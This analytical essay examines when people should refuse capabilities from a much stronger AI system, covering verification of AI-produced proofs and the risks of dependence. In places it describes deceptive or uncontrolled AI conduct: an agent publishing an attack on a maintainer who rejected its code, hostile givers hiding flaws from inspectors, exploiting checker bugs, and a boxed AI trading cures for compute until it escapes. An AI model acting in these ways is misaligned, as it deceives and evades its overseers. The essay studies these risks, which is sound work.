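# When people should refuse capabilities offered by a far more powerful AI system

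## What a capability gift is and what refusing one means

A capability gift is an enhancement, solution or resource that someone offers without payment to people who could not have produced it themselves. Such gifts are not new; vaccines given to a country without laboratories are one example. Artificial intelligence (AI) changes the scale, because an AI system that is much better than people at some kind of work can produce many things that nobody else could have made. The giver, which may be the system itself or the company or state that runs it, can then offer them at little cost. Many of these gifts will be well worth having. The hard cases are the offers that people would do better to decline, postpone or accept only on conditions.

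Writers on the subject often consider the extreme case in which the giver is a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every kind of thinking. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which requires a superintelligent mind to far outperform people in "virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every human player is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a combination of high intelligence, generality and autonomy, at or above the level of the most capable people, and treats superintelligence as its highly superhuman version. Autonomy, the ability to act independently, matters because a system that acts only when prompted cannot itself offer anyone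 a gift. People have to take its products to the recipients.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it serves want or would endorse. These can differ, since a man may want a drug tonight that he would not endorse taking if he knew what it does over ten years. Sparrow uses an older name, the "Friendly AI problem", for the task of ensuring that a superintelligent system keeps taking account of human interests.

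No AI system in late 2026 is a superintelligence, but the best ones already outperform human experts in some areas. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published hundreds of new results on open mathematical problems. Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision), as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's paid service. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, so the model presumably failed at most of what it tried. Other agents write software and publish on the web for days at a stretch, and governments have begun to use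 AI for their paperwork. A capability gift can therefore come from any system that is far ahead of the recipients in the matter at hand, even if it is not a superintelligence.

### Gifts, sales, commands and tools

Social scientists have argued for a century about whether gifts oblige people to give something back. The sociologist Elder-Vass, in *Defining the gift*, defines a gift as a voluntary transfer of goods or services with no compulsory transfer in return. The recipient may well give something back, but the transfer is still a gift if the giver cannot require this, as the anthropologist Testart also argues in *What is a gift?*. A purchase is not a gift because the buyer owes the price from the moment of the sale, even if they pay later.

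A trade isn't a gift either, even when what people give up isn't money. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a hypothetical AGI that relieves people of tiring decisions, from what to eat to how to vote, in exchange for their autonomy. If the same system required nothing in return, and its users then lost the habit of deciding, the relief would be a gift with a bad effect. People can lose their autonomy either way, but in a trade they can at least see beforehand what they would give up.

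Elder-Vass deliberately does not require that the giver gain nothing. His example is the New York nightclub owners who give fashion models free entry, drinks and meals. The models owe nothing, but their presence draws paying customers, and Elder-Vass calls such cases hybrids of gift and commodity. Several current AI offers are also hybrids. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced that federal, state, local and tribal governments in the United States would pay no licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and half price for usage. In December, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants* offered similar terms to that state's agencies. The licence is free but usage is sold at a discount, so the company earns more as the agencies use the system more.

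It also matters whether the giver hands something over or only lets the recipient use it. Elder-Vass points out that someone who passes a friend a phone to read a message has not given the phone away, because the friend gains no rights over it. A company that publishes a proof gives something it cannot take back, whereas one that lets an agency use its model for free keeps the model and provides a service, like a neighbour who mows an old man's lawn.

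States make offers too. South Korea plans to provide a free chatbot and public-service agent to all 52 million of its citizens through 2030 (Stan 2026, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*). The science ministry will run both services, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*. Elder-Vass treats welfare benefits as entitlements, not gifts, because the law obliges the state to pay them. By the same reasoning, a free chatbot is a gift as long as the government can choose to drop it, and would become an entitlement if the law guaranteed it. Citizens have a stronger complaint when they lose an entitlement than when a gift stops.

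A gift differs from a command because the recipient can say no. Elder-Vass applies the word "voluntary" only to the giver, so the definition of a capability gift must also require that the recipient can refuse. A system that put even a good medicine into the water supply would not be giving a gift, because it would be treating people without asking them.

Tools are harder to separate from gifts, because the same model can serve as either. Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human* favours what he calls Tool AI, and its chapter *Engineering the future* gives two conditions for it. People must be closely involved in what the system does and must not hand it the key decisions. Where the system does act by itself, there must be a guarantee that limits its scope. Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a number for the probability of something happening, along with a reason to believe that number. A chemist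 who has a program rank ten thousand compounds and then tests the best twenty is directing a tool. If she instead types one request and receives a finished drug that she cannot explain, she has still formally used a tool, but her position is much closer to that of someone who has received a gift.

### Three examples and the gap between giver and recipient

Solutions are the most familiar kind of capability gift. Suppose an AI system proposes a compound that clears a fatal disease in every patient who takes it, but no scientist can explain how it works. The compound solves a problem people had already identified, and they can see that it works. Without an explanation, though, they have no good way to predict how it will affect a patient's grandchildren or interact with the next new drug.

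An enhancement, such as a modification to the brain that raises intelligence, changes the recipient. Unlike with the cure, the person who later judges the decision is a product of it. If she says she is glad, her gladness may be a sign that the change was good for her, or it may just be an effect of the change.

A resource is something people keep drawing on, and free automated administration of a state would be a large one. The system would assess taxes, issue permits, pay benefits and draft budgets faster and more fairly than human officials. Nothing on that scale exists, but the parts are less fanciful than the brain change. OpenAI tells Californians to expect faster processing of applications and says its tools will help public servants manage budgets. Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that the United Arab Emirates has enlisted 17 partners in a plan to transform half of its government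 operations with AI within two years.

In all three examples, the recipients could not have made what they were given and cannot foresee everything it will do. These two facts usually go together, because people who spend twenty years developing a drug learn from its failures where it is dangerous, and people who receive only the finished drug miss those lessons. But someone who can't make a thing may still know what to expect from it. Almost nobody could build a refrigerator, yet people rarely worry about what one will do next, because other people understand refrigerators and millions of households have lived with them for decades. A capability gift from an AI system may have neither human experts who understand it nor a long record of use.

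The size of the gap also depends on the gift. OpenAI published many of its October proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, so mathematicians could confirm results they had been unable to find. No comparable check exists for a state's administration.

### Offers by companies and offers by AI systems

So far the givers have been companies and states. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented the October results, which the model had produced but had not offered to anyone. The company chose the problems, decided to publish and consulted an outside advisory group on how to do it.

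The nearest thing to an offer by an AI system itself came in February 2026. An account running on OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents, submitted a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, closed the submission, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). The agent's operator, who later came forward anonymously, had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes, and had then supervised it with replies of five to ten words. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI.

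Even on the most likely of these readings, the code was not a capability gift. The task was labelled "Good first issue", which projects use for jobs a newcomer could do, and a person had sent the agent out to make such offers. But the episode shows how an AI system's offer can differ from a company's. OpenAI has an address, a legal identity and a reputation to lose, whereas nobody could name the matplotlib agent's operator. The agent also ran on models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

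When a company makes the offer, the recipient has to trust both the company's intentions and the quality of what the AI system made.

### Four suppositions about the giver

Whether people should refuse depends a good deal on what they suppose about the giver, and the suppositions call for different precautions.

A hostile giver intends to do harm through the gift. If people had good reason to believe that a much stronger system was hostile, they should refuse nearly everything it offered, including gifts that look harmless, because a clever enemy would offer those first. Inspection gives little assurance when the giver understands the gift better than the inspectors do and has deliberately hidden the flaw.

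A mistaken giver intends no harm but is wrong about what helps, or about what else the gift will do. In an extreme case, Bostrom's thought experiment as Sparrow retells it, people build an AI to make paperclips, and it uses the people as raw material without grasping that this defeats the purpose of making paperclips. In a milder case, a cure works but slowly damages patients' hearing, which nobody had asked the system to protect. Testing is much more useful here than against an enemy, because nobody has hidden the error where the tests will miss it. The grounds for refusing are that people cannot check the gift well enough, or cannot undo it if it goes wrong.

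A gift from a self-interested giver may be exactly what it seems. The worry is that the giver will demand something in return later, once the recipients have closed their own laboratories or dismissed their own clerks. Self-interest can also protect people, because a giver that profits from what they produce has a reason to keep them healthy and productive. Most companies' offers are self-interested, which doesn't make them wrong. OpenAI says that it wants its mathematical results to advance human knowledge, and this may be true even though the company also gains from showing what its model can do.

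The remaining case is the benevolent giver, which wants what is good for people and is right about what that is. Its benevolence removes several grounds for refusal, but not all of them. People who receive every answer may stop looking for answers, however kind the source. Sparrow holds that even a friendly superintelligence would have the power to interfere with people as it pleased, and that this power alone would make them unfree, just as pets are still pets when their owners are kind. This case is a useful test because better alignment will not remove an objection that still applies when the giver is both kind and correct.

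Recipients rarely know which supposition is true, and more than one can be true at once. For example, a self-interested company may pass on a mistaken system's work in good faith.

### Declining, postponing and setting terms

Refusing a gift, in the strict sense, means declining it outright. A recipient can also postpone, keeping the offer open while waiting to learn more, or accept on terms, taking the gift but limiting its use or setting conditions for the giver. A country that is offered the unexplained cure could ban it, or hold it back until a first group of patients had lived with it for five years. The country could also allow the cure at once for patients who would otherwise die within months, on condition that the giver publishes all its data and that factories keep making the older treatment.

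Postponing works only if the giver is willing to wait. If the offer expires first, postponing amounts to refusing, and people have reason to ask why a giver that claims to wish them well has set a deadline. An offer is still a gift if the recipient sets conditions on accepting it, but it becomes a trade if the giver demands something in return.

A person, a community or humanity as a whole may refuse a gift, but not every gift can be refused at all three levels. An adult can decline the brain change for herself, although she may lose her job if most of her colleagues accept it. She cannot decline the automated administration of her country, though she can vote against it or leave. When a community refuses, it also refuses for members who would have said yes, which is serious if the gift is a cure and some of them are dying. And a community that decides each offer on its merits can still end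 up in gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over economy, culture and state through many small replacements of people by AI. Humanity has no body that could refuse on its behalf, and some gifts would affect everyone even if only one government or company accepted them.

### Never building the giver

Refusing a gift works only if the giver accepts the refusal. Aguirre's proposal would avoid this dependence by closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence, so that the most powerful givers are never built. He wants governments to track the computing power used for AI and set hard caps on it, for both training and running systems. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability for harm, and regulation would become stricter as systems became more capable. Aguirre argues that the caps are enforceable because only a handful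 of companies make the specialised chips.

Aguirre expects the loss to be surprisingly small. He argues that biologists and chemists with powerful tools could do most of what people hope for from AGI. If some great benefit needed AGI, humanity could wait until it knew how to build such a system safely, and almost everyone would still benefit. That "almost" leaves out the people who would die waiting. Aguirre concedes that cures would take longer and that this is a real loss, but those people would bear all of it. His assurance that tools are manageable also covers only systems about as powerful as the best ones of early 2025, and the models of late 2026 are well past that level.

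Aguirre and Yudkowsky would postpone building the giver rather than rule it out for ever. Aguirre writes that humanity may one day choose to build systems that are more like "wise and powerful benefactors", provided that it has first gained the necessary science and institutions and that it makes the choice deliberately. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it would be a great tragedy if people never created minds smarter than their own, but that rushing to create them would destroy the benefits. Sparrow's reasoning comes closer to outright refusal, because on his view the problem is the giver's power, which no amount of work on its motives would fix.

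Capability gifts would still arrive under Aguirre's limits on AI. A narrow drug-design program well within those limits could produce a cure that nobody understands.

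## Whether people can check what a stronger system gives them

People can sometimes check things they could not have made. If they can check something completely, the giver's motives hardly matter, since a valid proof is valid even if a liar wrote it. How fully people can check what they are given ranges from completely to hardly at all.

### Why checking can be easier than making

Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes trial and error, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. Many problems are similarly harder to solve than to check. The P versus NP question is whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) calls it the "Final Boss" of mathematics in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Most of his colleagues expect the answer to be no. If they are right,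 a strong solver can keep producing answers that a much weaker checker can confirm.

This advantage depends on what the giver claims. "These two numbers multiply to 8,051" is a claim about one object, and one calculation settles it. "This compound will not hurt anyone" is a claim about every patient, every dose and every combination with other drugs, including drugs not yet invented. Because one bad case would refute that claim and no number of good cases can prove it, a person who wants to be sure has to search for failures. Searching is the hard kind of work, and the giver is better at it.

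People checking a system's work also need to know beforehand what would count as success. They know this for arithmetic, but for a tax reform they would spend most of their time arguing about it.

### From a counterexample to strategic advice

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he had found with the help of the company's model Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Alpöge's map has the determinant −2 everywhere, yet it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2,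 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point. No map can undo that, because it would have to send one point back to three different points.

The mathematician Terence Tao called checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. A brute-force search would almost certainly have missed it, because Tao calculated that 1,299 coefficients had to cancel, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the counterexample with the proof-checking program Isabelle on the day it was announced. The whole counterexample fits on three lines, so even a hostile system could not have hidden anything in it.

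The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge released on 20 November 2026, is just as certain but far too long to read. The hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and it gives the best possible control over how the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge worked with Claude, and his note announcing the result says that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". He published no paper, only 17.4 million lines of Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 68 years to read at ten pages a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the checking program con-leche went through the exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

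No program can do the same for a drug, because no one has a complete formal description of the human body. Drugs are tested in trials instead, which give only statistical assurance. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the harm affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. A drug with 50 million users could still harm 50,000 of them. Trials also miss harms that appear after the trial ends. Doctors gave the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women from the 1940s on, but researchers didn't link it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters until 1971.

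Software can be easier or harder to check than a drug. A short program with an exact specification is almost as easy to check as a theorem, because people can prove that it meets the specification. But the proof covers only the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing a proven version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with many generated inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. Large programs rarely have an exact specification, and testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Unlike a drug, software can also behave well on the testers' machines and differently elsewhere. Training data and AI models can also pass safety screening and still be harmful.

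Strategic advice is the hardest of these capabilities to check. Suppose a system advises a small country to leave its defence alliance. Officials can check the facts it cites and redo its calculations, but they cannot easily tell which considerations it left out. Anyone able to judge that would have had little need for the advice. Nor can the country test the advice repeatedly, as a chess player can test a program's recommendations over ten thousand games. It makes the decision once and never learns how the alternative would have gone, so even if war breaks out five years later, the advice may have been right. Waiting for more evidence helps with a drug, but with strategic advice it often means missing the chance to act on it.

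### What a formal certificate settles

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. It checks a proof the same way whether the proof came from a person, a machine or chance.

When an AI system writes the code, a pass from Lean is not enough to trust the proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained why in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), posted on the Xena blog eight days before the Riemann proof appeared. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists his four questions: whether the statement in Lean means the same as the one in ordinary mathematical language, whether the code compiles (runs through Lean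 without errors), whether the theorem it proves is the one it announces, and whether the proof passes only because of a flaw in the kernel.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that all four questions had good answers within about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported Mathlib's statement more than a year before the proof, so people had fixed the question before Claude helped with the answer. This matters because a system that writes both can make the question easier without anyone noticing.

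Even an honest provider can supply a formal proof that does not verify the main claim. Of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 came with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026). One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

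The checker itself can also be wrong. In July 2026 a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel. According to the Lean developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it also passed an outdated version of the main outside checker, nanoda, which had an unrelated bug. The developers posted a fix within an hour of the bug report. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean 4.33.1 putting blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof because of a fault outside the kernel. Sutherland compiled the Riemann code in that version, so the compile alone would have been weak evidence that the proof was correct. The stronger evidence comes from separately written checkers, which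 read an exported file of the proof that contains nothing to run.

Aaronson thinks a "sufficiently motivated AI" could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws in Lean to prove something false. He sees no sign that this has happened, and he noted in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction. A false proof of the Riemann result would have had to pass several checking programs written in different languages, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false theorem.

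Checking a formal proof confirms the theorem but not the explanation that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument counted −1 as a double root and 1 as a single root, which is the wrong way round. When asked to write this argument in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, the model instead produced a correct proof, which compiled. A user who saw only that it had compiled would have kept believing the faulty argument. OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, has the same mismatch. At one step the written proof claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives, while the Lean code needs five. Bastounis and his co-authors say only that the Lean code gives no assurance that the written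 proof is right, not that the written proof is wrong.

The Riemann proof avoids this problem because it has no written version that could be wrong, but that also leaves it without an explanation. Maier points out that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the argument from start to finish. Alpöge expects it to become much simpler. Until then, mathematicians can rely on the result, which thousands of published theorems already assume, but they cannot easily apply the idea behind it to other problems. Proving a theorem also does not show how people will use it. A correct, certified method for factoring large numbers quickly could break much of the encryption now in use.

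### How much a passed test is worth

Most capabilities that a stronger system gives people come without proof that they are safe, so people have to rely on tests that sometimes miss a harmful one. Suppose people receive 1,000 capabilities, 100 of which carry a hidden harm, and their test catches 80% of the harmful ones and passes all the safe ones. Then 20 harmful capabilities and 900 safe ones pass, so a capability that passes has a 20 in 920 chance of being harmful, or about 2.2%.

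Accepting everything that passed the test brings 900 benefits and 20 losses, so it does more good than harm on average only if one loss is less than 45 times as large as one benefit. A drug that spares each user a week of illness, but would shorten their life by two years if it were harmful, fails this standard even after passing the test.

If the giver can hide harm well enough to cut detection from 80% to 5%, 95 harmful gifts pass the test. The chance that a gift that passes is harmful is then about 9.5%, and the limit falls to about 9.5 times the benefit, compared with 9 times without any test. The test is almost worthless at that point, even though a pass still looks reassuring.

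If p is the chance before testing that a gift is harmful, and d is the share of harmful gifts that the test catches, then accepting a gift that passes is worthwhile only if the loss from a harmful one is less than (1 − p) / (p × (1 − d)) times the benefit. The table shows how much this limit depends on p and d.

| Chance of harm before the test | Share of harmful gifts caught | Chance of harm after a pass | Largest acceptable loss, in multiples of the benefit |
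|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0.2% | 495 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.95% | 104 |
| 10% | 80% | 2.2% | 45 |
| 10% | 5% | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 80% | 17% | 5 |
| 50% | 5% | 49% | 1.05 |

A second test with the same 80% detection rate would cut the 20 missed gifts to 4 and raise the limit from 45 to 225, but only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If both tests miss the same kind of harm, the second would catch none of those 20.

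Testing also works less well on deliberate traps than on honest mistakes. Suppose 80 of the 100 harmful gifts are mistakes, of which the test catches 80%, and 20 are traps, of which it catches 5%. Then 16 mistakes and 19 traps get through. Traps made up a fifth of the harmful gifts before the test and make up more than half of those that pass it. Testing can therefore make a gift much safer overall and still leave people exposed mainly to systems that mean them harm.

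The figure of 10% is made up, and real recipients would have to estimate their own, most obviously from the giver's record. Three of the roughly 400 OpenAI papers without Lean code have needed retraction because of a sign error, which is less than 1%. But that rate includes only mathematical errors found within a few weeks, and it doesn't measure harm to anybody. A good record on small gifts is also weak evidence about a large one if the giver had nothing to gain from cheating earlier. Recipients can learn more by testing the system on questions where it would benefit from cheating and they already know the right answer, although a capable system may recognise the test. They can also ask what the company behind the system stands to gain.

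None of this gives a precise probability of harm for a kind of gift that has never existed before, but people can work out how high that probability would have to be before they should refuse. If the loss would be 100 times the benefit and the test catches 80% of harmful gifts, the threshold is about 4.8%. If the test catches only 5%, the threshold is about 1%. Two people who disagree over whether the risk is 10% or 30% can then agree to refuse, because both estimates are above the threshold. Their disagreement would matter only if one of the estimates fell below it.

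The calculation averages losses over many gifts. That is reasonable for software updates, but if one of the 20 harmful gifts that slipped through killed everyone, nobody would be left to benefit from the 900 sound ones.

### A message from space

In *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018), the astronomer Michael Hippke and the physicist John Learned ask what people should do with a long message from an extraterrestrial civilisation, a gift with this kind of worst case. People can print a simple picture and study it on paper. A complex message would need a computer, and from then on people may be running the sender's code. To read a compressed message, for instance, someone has to execute the instructions for unpacking it, which take billions of steps, too many to do by hand. Even typesetting languages for mathematics are full programming languages. Their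 example, eight years before Alpöge's announcement, was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Earlier writers had proposed studying messages from extraterrestrials on isolated computers. Hippke and Learned respond with a hypothetical message that contains an AI system, described as a friendly library that will answer questions. People run it in a box on the moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. They must talk to it to learn anything, and it offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power. After the first trade, it is hard to say where to stop. The cure might be blueprints for tiny robots that nobody understands. A guard whose daughter is dying might give in even if the institution does not, or word could leak out and a public movement could demand the system's release. They argue that if the chance of escape in each period is above zero, the system will eventually get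 out.

Hippke and Learned conclude that nobody can be certain of making a complex message safe, and that risk-averse people should destroy it. They would not destroy it themselves, because they consider the danger very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read the message. The proof of impossibility therefore does not settle whether to read it. In terms of the calculation above, they put the chance of harm low enough that the possible benefit outweighs even a catastrophic loss, but they have no record of earlier messages to base that estimate on.

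One step in the argument is incomplete, because the total chance of escape may stay small if people end the experiment after a week or improve the box so that the chance keeps shrinking. A constant 1% chance each year does add up to about 63% over a century.

Much of the argument also applies to AI. People would again be running code they do not fully understand, from a source that may be better at persuasion than they are at resisting it, and a guard with a sick daughter would face the same temptation. The demand for certainty applies less well, because no bridge, vaccine or human adviser meets it either. People also have options with an AI system that they would not have with a distant sender. They can ask it the same question a thousand times, study how it works inside, build up a record of what it has given them before and insist on a form that is easy to check. Reading the Riemann proof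 as an inert export came close to the decontamination that Hippke and Learned call impossible, but it worked only because the recipients just wanted to know whether the theorem was true. If they had wanted a cure, they could have read the file safely but would still have had to decide whether to take the drug.

AI is worse in one respect, because refusing a gift doesn't get rid of it. If an AI company's customers refuse one, the system that made it is still running and can offer it to someone else, whereas a government that received the only copy of a message could destroy it.

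### Asking the giver, or a system like it

Asking the system whether a capability is safe provides no information if it would give the same answer for sound and harmful ones. A hostile system would call a harmful capability safe, and so would one that mistakenly believed it was. An honest system can also be out of date. About two days after the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what mathematicians had believed about the conjecture beforehand. Claude replied that no counterexample had been found, though a few minutes of arithmetic would have confirmed the new one.

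Asking a different system helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first one's. Models trained on similar data by similar methods may share blind spots, and two systems with the same hidden aim would have a reason to vouch for each other. Errors can also spread between programs with no aims when one is derived from another, as in the Collatz case. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its code for that part was ported from the kernel. The separately written checker nanoda accepted the "disproof" only because of an unrelated bug.

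AI systems helped to check the Riemann proof. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Claude wrote the con-leche checker, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). But nobody had to trust Claude, because Sutherland published the files, logs and commands, so anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the work using checkers that Claude had not written.

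An AI system's report of a fault is more useful than its approval, because people can check the fault themselves. On the day the Lean proof appeared, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a broader form of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it, Torres reports. Mathematicians could check those problems in the text, but if the models had found nothing, no one would have known whether the proof was sound or the models had missed something. With a drug or a strategy, even a reported fault can be hard to confirm, and a hostile system could invent plausible faults to make people refuse something that would have helped them.

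## Help that replaces a person's own choices and skills

People may have a reason to refuse a capability even if it has passed every check, it does exactly what the giver said it would, and the giver wants nothing in return. Good help can leave people with fewer decisions to make and less skill at making them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) describes two ways that help from a much more capable helper can replace a person's own choices and efforts. The help may be so strong that things turn out well whatever the person does. Or people may believe the help is so reliable that they stop trying, although their efforts would still make a difference. Human helpers seldom cause the first problem, because they cannot predict or steer another person's life closely enough, but they can easily weaken someone's motivation to try. Yudkowsky gives the example of children with a hundred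 million dollars in a trust fund, who don't need to do much even though there is still plenty they could do.

A helper could try to keep people motivated by threatening to let them fail and then rescuing them anyway. Yudkowsky points out that this did not work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank while investors came to count on it for rescue. A superintelligence might deceive people more successfully, but he objects to that too, because people want to steer their own lives and not merely believe that they do.

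### The AI that adds $250

Yudkowsky imagines a powerful AI that ensures someone ends up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that they will make $999,750 if left alone, so it gives them $250, and they go on to earn the rest. If they had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given them the whole million. So although it seems obvious that they made 99.975% of the money themselves, seen this way, their work made no difference to how much they ended up with.

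Another AI gives the person $1,000,000 regardless of what it expects them to earn. They earn the same $999,750 and finish with $1,999,750. This AI gives 4,000 times as much, yet Yudkowsky argues that it interferes less, because every dollar the person earned increased their total.

Suppose someone earns e dollars by their own efforts. An AI that tops people up to $1,000,000 leaves them with e or $1,000,000, whichever is larger, while an AI that gives everyone a flat $1,000,000 leaves them with e + $1,000,000.

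| Earned by own efforts | Total with the top-up | Total with the flat gift |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

The same contrast appears in welfare policy. If a benefit shrinks by a dollar for every dollar people earn, low earners gain nothing by working, whereas a basic income paid to everyone lets them keep each dollar they earn (before tax). A flat gift can still weaken the motive to work, because someone who already has a million dollars may not bother to earn another million, like the children with the trust fund. A top-up can also be fairly harmless if the floor is low. An AI that only guaranteed everyone at least $15,000 a year would remove the link between work and income for people who would otherwise be destitute, and few of them would mind.

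The AI hands over the $250 and then leaves, so a person's effort still seems to matter, because someone who stopped working at that point would have only $250. Yudkowsky's answer relies on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about a predictor that puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second, smaller prize alone. People who leave the smaller prize reason that a good predictor will have foreseen whatever they decide. Similarly, a person who was going to stop working would never have received just $250. This reasoning depends on how accurately the AI predicts. If it often guesses wrong, people's efforts do change how much they end up with.

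An obvious objection is that this makes the value of someone's efforts depend on the giver's reasons. Suppose the AI with the flat gift had given its million because it wanted the person to finish with exactly $1,999,750. The gift, the work and the total would be the same, but on Yudkowsky's view the person would no longer be steering their own future. A well-meaning AI would then have to consider how it reached its decisions as well as what it did.

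Yudkowsky accepts this consequence. People sometimes care about how they reach a result as well as the result itself, and he thinks a helper should respect that even when it is awkward to do so. He adds that the AI's reasoning and its action are not really separate, since an AI that wasn't aiming at $1,000,000 would be very unlikely to hand over exactly $250.

A reader's comment under the essay suggests a simpler answer, that what matters is what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less hard. The AI's reasoning matters only because it determines this. An AI set on a total of $1,999,750 would have given less to someone who earned more. People care about such facts in ordinary life. If a man's father would secretly have covered any loss his shop made, the man has not run quite the business he thinks he has, even if the shop never lost money and the father never paid. When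 recipients set terms, they can therefore ask the AI to announce a rule and then check whether it follows that rule, since they can't judge its motives with much confidence.

The best help Yudkowsky can think of is a world with better rules, stable and simple enough that people can use them for their own purposes, and no further meddling. He took the idea from courts that follow precedent, which makes the law predictable enough for people to plan around. A vaccine is help of this kind, because it changes what people can expect from life without further interference. An automated administration would do the opposite if it kept adjusting each family's taxes until the family reached an income the administration had chosen, even if every family ended up richer. One commenter doubted that these two kinds of help can be separated, because rules that improve life in the ways people care about may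 be too complicated to apply without an intelligent mind.

### Whether it matters who finds the cure

Yudkowsky says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he would not care whether he or the AI succeeded. This is a large exception, because cancer kills about ten million people a year. If human researchers needed just one more year than the AI to find a complete cure, refusing the AI's cure to preserve their agency would let millions of people die. A human laboratory that found the cure first would likewise not be entitled to withhold it so that its competitors could have the satisfaction of finding it.

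Researchers who have spent thirty years on a disease lose something when someone else cures it, but that has always been a risk of research. The patients gain agency as well as health, since a woman who would have died at 40 may have another forty years to make choices. Even someone who cared only about people's control over their own lives should therefore accept the cure.

The cure is an easy case because nearly all of its value lies in the result. A marathon's value lies mainly in running it, so a taxi that covers the distance faster is no use to someone who wants to run. Many gifts fall in between. A town council wants a sensible budget, but its members may also want the town to decide for itself how to spend its money. One test is whether the recipients would be satisfied with the result if someone else had done all the work. If so, the loss of agency is a weak reason to refuse. If not,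 the gift may still be worth taking, but it won't give them everything they wanted.

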